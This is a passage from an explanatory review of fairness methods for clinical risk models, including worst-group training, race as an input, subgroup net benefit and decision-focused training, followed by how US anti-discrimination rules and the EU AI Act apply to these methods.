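Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.50 each and have losses of 0.30 and 0.50. With η = 1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55 after one round. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.12 and 0.88. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as its weight rises, which slows the shift.

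Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on five tasks. Three used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission. The other two used smaller American databases to predict death in intensive care. The researchers also tried training a separate model for each group, training on batches with equal numbers from each group, and choosing among ordinary models by how well they performed in the worst-off group.

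Identifying the worst-off group was difficult because a group's loss depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how well the model predicts it. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 30. A model that gave everyone their age group's death rate would have a cross-entropy of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. DRO would therefore concentrate on the older patients, although the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.73 in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues tried versions of DRO that subtracted this baseline from each group's loss, adjusted for group size, or set the weights by AUROC.

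These methods rarely beat ordinary training on all the data, overall or in any group. DRO across age groups lowered AUROC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients. The exceptions were mostly in calibration. For Black patients, the ordinary model's predicted risk of death was wrong by 0.65 percentage points on average, and batches balanced by race cut this error by 0.35 points. Separate models cut the error by about 0.3 points for patients aged 18 to 30 and for those aged 30 to 45.

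Even these gains may be due to chance. For hospital deaths, the paper compares six alternatives with ordinary training in 13 groups on three measures, or 234 comparisons in all. If the alternatives performed no differently from ordinary training, about six comparisons would still show a significant improvement by chance, and the paper reports eight or nine. This is only a rough check because the comparisons overlap.

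The statin study gave a similar result. Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training with separate models, DRO, and penalties on gaps in loss or AUROC. The groups were based on race, sex, or conditions that raise cardiovascular risk, such as diabetes and kidney disease. Neither DRO nor the penalties improved AUROC in any group, and most versions lowered it substantially. A few methods slightly increased net benefit for some groups. But after the researchers adjusted each group's threshold for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. They fitted that adjustment to the test patients, about 1.45 million people, so a small hospital would probably gain less from it.

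A flexible network trained on that much data has probably already learned most of what the records contain about each group, and giving a group more weight adds no information. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the methods might still help with simpler models, smaller datasets or extreme imbalance between groups. Lett and colleagues' study of emergency admissions is somewhat more encouraging, but AUROC did not improve, so the algorithm may have missed fewer admissions by flagging more patients rather than ranking them better.

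Some researchers advise developers who need better predictions for one group to collect data from more patients in that group, or to add measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. They also suggest learning from several hospitals' records without moving them, or starting from a model trained on a much larger population.

### Keeping or removing race

Leaving race out of a model can guard against treating race as biology, but it can also make risk estimates wrong for whole groups. In the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the model without race would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened even though they could expect to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of white patients who could expect more harm than good.

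The model without race estimates a 1.9% risk of diabetes for a 40-year-old white patient with a body mass index of 20.5. This is above the 1.5% screening threshold, but only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes.

As with the separate thresholds discussed earlier, the harm to each unscreened Asian patient is small. At a 1.5% threshold, screening someone with a 2% risk has a net benefit of about 0.005 of a detected case. If everyone in the 14% had that risk, the total loss would equal about 0.7 detected cases per 1,000 Asian patients. The loss would be larger if the disease were more dangerous or if risk differed more between groups.

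The bowel cancer study has more mixed results. Khor and colleagues compared a model that left out race with one that included race and let its effect vary by cancer stage. They flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%. This threshold is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The table gives each group's net benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible for that group.

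| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
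| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Adding race raised the scores of groups with more recurrences and lowered those of white patients. Each model missed about 34 recurrences, but the model with race missed about ten more among white patients and ten fewer among everyone else. The largest gap between groups in false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. By equalized odds, the model with race was clearly worse on false positives and only slightly better on false negatives.

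Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients. The strongest evidence for this is on calibration. For Black patients, the curve that converts scores into observed risks had a slope of 1.51 without race, about the same as in the invented recalibration example, and 1.09 with race. But AUROC did not rise in any group, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients. Net benefit rose for the Hispanic group and the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group and fell for the other two. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have been better than using either model. The paper gives no margins of error for net benefit, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

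For Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the model with race caught about five more recurrences and raised about 75 more false alarms, or about 15 false alarms for each additional recurrence caught. At the researchers' 5% threshold, up to 19 are acceptable, so including race was worthwhile by their own standard.

Developers can remove race from some models if they find better inputs to replace it, as UTICalc's developers did. The diabetes model had no such replacement for ethnicity among its inputs. A developer who deletes race without looking for a replacement should expect miscalibrated scores.

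### Measuring what each group gains

Ordinary net benefit can't show whether one group is worse off than another. If nobody gets treatment, it is zero for every group, although a group with more disease suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put the burden of disease back into the formula:

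subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of cases, or of deaths, that the treatment prevents, not a penalty weight. A group scores 1 if nobody falls ill, and 0 if everybody falls ill and nobody is treated.

Suppose the drug prevents 30% of cases in the invented model of 200 patients. The table applies the formula to the net benefits calculated earlier.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap |
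|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 10% threshold for both groups | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.073 |
| Equalized odds, with random selection | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.079 |

Equalized odds lowers net benefit in both groups and leaves a wider gap between them than the single threshold does. Which group needs help also depends on whether the measure is error rates or subgroup net benefit. Group B has the higher rate of missed cases, but group A has worse health, with twice as many people falling ill.

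Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose raising the score of the lowest-scoring group. The whole population's score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, so when treatment is plentiful, a hospital can do the most good overall by using the model that works best for each group.

They tested the idea on about 478,000 British volunteers, using a model to choose people for a lifestyle programme to prevent diabetes. The threshold was a five-year risk of 15%, and they assumed the programme prevents 58% of cases. The figures are subgroup net benefits per 10,000 people.

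| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model that includes ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

The Asian group started lowest and gained the most. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and "other" groups, and the Asian group lost 32 of the 55 points it had gained. Separate regressions for each ethnic group, supplemented with similar patients from the other groups, did about as well as the single model with ethnicity. Enrolling a random 5% of people narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups by 25 points, but only by harming both, so the gap alone is a poor measure of whether a method helps.

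When screening places are limited, a programme has to choose between the total benefit and the benefit to the worst-off group. In a second test, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated lung cancer screening with scans for at most 3% of people. Choosing thresholds to favour the most deprived fifth of the population, instead of everyone, improved that fifth's score by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by 0.8. Screening without a limit raised the overall score by less than 3 per 10,000, so the loss of 0.8 is more than a quarter of what the programme could achieve, although the researchers describe it as very small.

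The method depends on an assumed threshold and treatment effect, and estimates for small groups are imprecise. Anderson and colleagues object that net benefit adds up gains and losses, so it can't represent a patient who would accept a worse average outcome to avoid a small chance of a very bad one. A decision tree, such as the one they built for urinary infections, can represent that preference.

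### Training for the decision itself

If net benefit is the right way to judge a model, a developer might try to train on it directly. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) replaced the jump at the threshold with a sigmoid, much as the threshold-based fairness penalties do. They started from an ordinary trained model, made the sigmoid steeper in three stages, and kept the version with the highest unsmoothed net benefit.

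On 3,781 people from the Framingham heart study, the smoothed objective gave no consistent improvement. With logistic regression and a 20% threshold, net benefit fell from 0.0515 to 0.0481, a loss of about three true positives per 1,000 people. Across 44 other datasets, few of them medical, it raised the average for logistic regression from 56.7% to 57.7% of the maximum, but this gain disappeared when training data were scarce. It did not help either of the two more flexible model types.

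The gains were larger where logistic regression was too simple for the data. A simple model may fit patients near the threshold badly because it has to fit everyone, and training on net benefit focuses the fit on those patients. The same might hold for a small group whose pattern differs from the majority's, but Gorgels and colleagues did not compare patient groups.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) is about dividing a fixed budget among patients. Its model predicts how much each patient would benefit from care, and a formula then allocates the budget to make the benefits large and evenly spread. The parameter α sets how much the formula favours patients who would otherwise benefit little. Training minimizes "regret", which is how far the resulting allocation falls short of the one that perfect predictions would give. It can also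 penalize overall prediction error and differences in error between groups.

Wang and Chen tested this on the data of Obermeyer and colleagues, which covers 48,784 patients, 11% of them Black. They constructed each patient's benefit from the number of chronic illnesses and avoidable medical costs, and set the budget at 30% of the cost of giving everyone a full unit of care. At α = 2, a linear model trained only to predict accurately fell 19% short of the best allocation, and adding regret to its training cut the shortfall to 13%. For a larger neural network, the shortfall fell only from 13.9% to 12.9%, so a better predictor removed most of the need for the method.

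Training the larger network on regret alone raised the difference in prediction error between Black and other patients from 21 to 71 on the paper's scale. Adding a penalty on that difference reduced it to 27 without worsening the allocation.

The evidence that the method improves fairness between groups is weaker than it looks. The method had lower regret at α = 2 but not at 0.5 or 1.5, the two settings where group membership affected the allocation. Wang and Chen show that at α = 2 their formula gives the same result whether or not it takes groups into account, so the gain there came from spreading benefits more evenly among individuals.

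The table compares the methods, including the extra data that Pfohl and colleagues recommend.

| Method | What it equalizes or improves | What it needs | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group recalibration | Match between scores and observed risk in each group | Enough known outcomes in each group; the group label at every use | Can worsen calibration in small groups; leaves error rates unequal |
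| Separate models | Fit to each group's own pattern of risk | Many outcomes in each group | Lower AUROC for small groups |
| Worst-group training | Loss or AUROC of the worst-served group | A sound way to tell which group is worst served | Usually no gain; often lower AUROC |
| Race as an input | Calibration by race | Reliable records of race | Can widen gaps in error rates; may present social causes as biology |
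| Raising the lowest subgroup net benefit | Health of the worst-off group | A threshold and an estimate of the treatment's effect | Less benefit overall when places are limited |
| Training on smoothed net benefit | Decisions near the threshold | A fixed threshold and an ordinary model to start from | No consistent gain; untested on patient groups |
| Decision-focused training | Fairness of the final allocation | A budget, a fairness formula and data on each patient's benefit | Larger gaps in prediction error unless training penalizes them |
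| More patients or better measurements | Prediction in the groups that lack data | Time, money and patients' cooperation | Expense; these studies recommend it but did not test it |

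## Does anti-discrimination law ask for equal error rates?

American law forbids discrimination through clinical risk models, but it doesn't define discrimination as unequal error rates. A hospital that equalized error rates by setting a different threshold for each race might break the law. The main rule is section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money.

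### Whom the rule binds and what it demands

The rule binds organizations that receive money from HHS or run its programmes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists providers that receive Medicare Part A or B payments, Medicaid agencies, and insurers on the federal and state marketplaces. The rule therefore covers nearly every American hospital, but generally not the company that built the model. La Cava and colleagues point out that a hospital is responsible for discrimination that results from its use of a tool, even if someone else developed it.

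The rule has three parts:

- Hospitals must not discriminate through the use of "patient care decision support tools". This took effect on 5 July 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each of those tools, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

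The duties to identify and mitigate took effect on 1 May 2025. The term "tools" covers anything that supports a clinical decision, automated or not, including paper flowcharts and neural networks.

The civil rights office at HHS explained "reasonable efforts" in a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. To identify risky tools, a hospital might read published studies, consult registries of AI tools or ask vendors which inputs their products use. To reduce the risk, it might write policies, train staff to override doubtful recommendations, or audit how a tool performs in practice. HHS requires none of these steps in particular and expects more of a large hospital than of a small practice. None of the steps requires calculating an error rate.

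The letter's most detailed example is an older equation for kidney function, which gave a different result depending on whether the doctor entered "Black" or "non-Black". Studies linked it to fewer specialist referrals and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. HHS suggests switching to the newer equation, which leaves out race. A hospital that keeps the older equation must try to ensure that patients entered as Black get the services they would have qualified for if entered as non-Black.

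That standard compares one patient's care under two entries for race, whereas equalized odds compares error rates among different patients. It can favour the less accurate model. In the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the model that included race gave different scores to people with the same age and body mass index, so a hospital using it would have to show efforts to reduce the risk of racial discrimination. The model without race would attract less attention, although it underestimated Asian patients' risk.

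Another example in the letter is closer to calibration. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light shone through the skin, can overestimate it in patients of colour, which can delay their care. HHS suggests training staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble and auditing whether they do. Oximeters do not take race as an input, so it is unclear why they fall under a duty that depends on a tool's inputs.

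### Can a hospital know that it complies?

La Cava and colleagues argue that anti-discrimination law often can't ask for equal error rates, because it doesn't specify which errors amount to discrimination. A model can deny someone a benefit by missing an illness or by sending a healthy person for treatment, and when base rates differ, no realistic model can equalize both error rates and positive predictive value. In their simulation of two groups with outcome rates of 20% and 50%, thresholds that equalize one measure leave the other unequal, and a patient could plausibly call either result unfair. They cite the philosophical maxim "ought implies can" to argue that a duty not to discriminate implies that a non-discriminatory design is available.

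This is a good objection to the flat ban in the first part of the rule. It is weaker against the other two parts, which require only reasonable efforts, so a hospital can comply with them without equalizing anything. But a hospital that has made those efforts could still face a complaint that its tool discriminates, because the rule has no comprehensive safe harbour (a set of steps that would guarantee compliance). La Cava and colleagues want HHS or a similar body to publish a standard guide that gives hospitals some legal protection. Until then, they advise developers to state what benefit a tool should bring and choose a metric to match. For example, if missed cases do the most harm, developers should prioritize false negative rates, even if other measures then differ more between groups.

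Critics also object to the rule's focus on inputs. A hospital has to keep monitoring any tool that uses a protected attribute, so it may prefer tools that don't, even if they perform worse or lead to less equitable care. The rule could therefore discourage the use of tools that include race to reduce bias. This pressure probably falls mainly on race. Almost every risk calculator uses age or sex, including PREVENT and the current version of UTICalc, and nobody is likely to remove age from a heart-risk model. HHS calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need little mitigation.

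Tools that don't use protected attributes can still discriminate through proxies, which are inputs that correlate with race or sex. La Cava and colleagues give the example of chest X-ray models, which have performed worse for underserved patients without using any protected attribute. They also cite the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which left out race, but that example fits less well because the model used age and sex and so would fall under the duty to mitigate. La Cava and colleagues would have hospitals first audit tools that predict outcomes with well-documented disparities, whatever inputs the tools use.

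The rule is also weak in the effort it expects. HHS's cost estimate assumed that an organization could review all its tools in one hour, whereas reviewing the two-variable kidney equation took ten months. The rule also bans discrimination on any combination of attributes, but few hospitals have enough patients to measure such discrimination. Suing over it is difficult too, because the older laws that Section 1557 relies on for enforcement often cover one attribute each and have their own case law. If a model serves a Black woman worse than both Black men and white women, she may struggle to fit her claim into either the race law or the sex law.

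### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not the harm is intended. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, gives the example of *CVS v. Doe*, in which patients argued that an insurance plan's requirement to use mail-order pharmacies had a discriminatory effect on people with HIV.

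Developers rarely intend unequal error rates, so a legal challenge to them would usually be a disparate impact claim. La Cava and colleagues expect most lawsuits over clinical tools to be of this kind. Traditionally, a statistical gap alone has not been enough to win. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the claimant must then identify an alternative that would serve that need about as well with less disparity.

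In the invented model of 200 patients, patients in group B could show that the model caught 60% of their future cases and 90% of group A's. The hospital would have a strong defence, because it offered the drug to everyone with a risk of at least 10% and equalizing the odds would lower net benefit in both groups. A hospital using the cost model would have a weaker defence, because a better label was available and removed most of the bias on one measure.

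### The rule's status in late 2026

Section 92.210 is still in the regulations. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions. Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026), an insurance broker's summary, adds that a Texas judge had earlier postponed the whole rule in Texas and Montana. La Cava and colleagues, in an article accepted in November 2025, describe the injunctions as affecting only the gender-identity provision and report no challenge to the part on clinical tools.

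The larger change came through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and the Department of Commerce (2026) and HHS did the same in April and July 2026. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. It might therefore still question a hospital that knew its model missed far more illness in Black patients and kept using it unchanged.

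LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the July change is limited to Title VI. It therefore didn't amend section 92.210, the rule on clinical tools, and it doesn't concern sex, age or disability. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for race discrimination, so it is unclear whether an unintended racial gap in error rates can still violate section 92.210.

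Private lawsuits may not provide enough enforcement. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Courts have allowed individuals to sue under Section 1557, but La Cava and colleagues are unsure whether such suits will be common or effective, and a court could decide that the *Sandoval* limit also applies to race claims under Section 1557.

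In June 2026 HHS promised to keep enforcing the rest of the 2024 rule, including its protections against discrimination by race, age and disability. Neither that announcement nor the one in July mentions clinical algorithms. The letter explaining "reasonable efforts" dates from the last days of the Biden administration, and a later administration can revise such guidance without formal rulemaking. La Cava and colleagues expected the rule to last for some time, because repealing it would require public notice and comment. That expectation looks less secure now that HHS has changed its Title VI regulations without notice and comment.

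### Why thresholds and penalties raise different questions

The methods described in earlier sections differ in when they need to know a patient's race.

| Method | Race needed during development | Race needed for each new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Group recalibration | Yes | Yes |
| Race as an input | Yes | Yes |
| Training penalty | Yes | No, unless race is also an input |
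| Other inputs in place of race, as in UTICalc | No | No |

Separate thresholds are the clearest problem. Under equal opportunity in the invented model, a patient with a 20% risk would get the drug in group B but not in group A. If the groups were races, the hospital would be withholding treatment from someone because of their race, which is disparate treatment even if the motive is good. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina for considering race in admissions. It held Harvard, a private university, to the constitutional standard because Title VI applied.

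A hospital's best defence of a lower threshold for group B would be accuracy. If doctors have missed much of the disease in that group, the lower threshold can apply the same actual risk cutoff to everyone. La Cava and colleagues write that minimizing disparate impact may require using protected attributes explicitly, for example by setting group-specific thresholds.

The July 2026 rule makes it harder to defend choosing thresholds by race so that true positive rates match. According to LeadingAge, the rule deleted a provision that let funded organizations give "special consideration" to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. HHS also argued that the old rules encouraged "racial balancing". Paula Stannard, director of its civil rights office, said the department would not pressure doctors or hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Choosing thresholds this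 way is close to what she describes.

A training penalty uses race only while the developer is building the model. The finished model can score patients without using their race, so two patients whose records differ only in race get the same score. This makes it harder to claim disparate treatment.

A court could still find intentional discrimination, because the developer chose the model partly for its effect on racial groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated intentionally when it threw out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. A court might view the penalty in the same way, or it might treat it as an ordinary design choice, made before any patient had received a score. Courts do not appear to have decided this question for medical models.

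Applying one shared threshold to distorted risk scores can affect patients in the same way as setting a separate threshold for each group, although a model without race as an input can do this only through proxies. The shared threshold looks safer in court, but the distorted scores make it harder for a doctor to see what each group has lost.

The law leaves more room for distinctions by sex. HHS's explanation of the 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024) allows providers to use them in individual care if they cause no more than "de minimis", or trivial, harm. Even so, an American hospital might not be able to copy the Swedish screening programme. Men with stool results between 40 and 80 don't get the colonoscopy that women with the same results do, and the harm to a man with an undetected cancer is not trivial. The hospital could avoid the problem by using the lower cut-off for both sexes,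 if it could provide the extra colonoscopies.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on developers instead of hospitals. It treats medical software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Their instructions for users must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The Act names no fairness metric and sets no limit on gaps in error rates. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

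Developers need ethnicity labels to calculate a fairness penalty across ethnic groups and to check its results, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process this data, under safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
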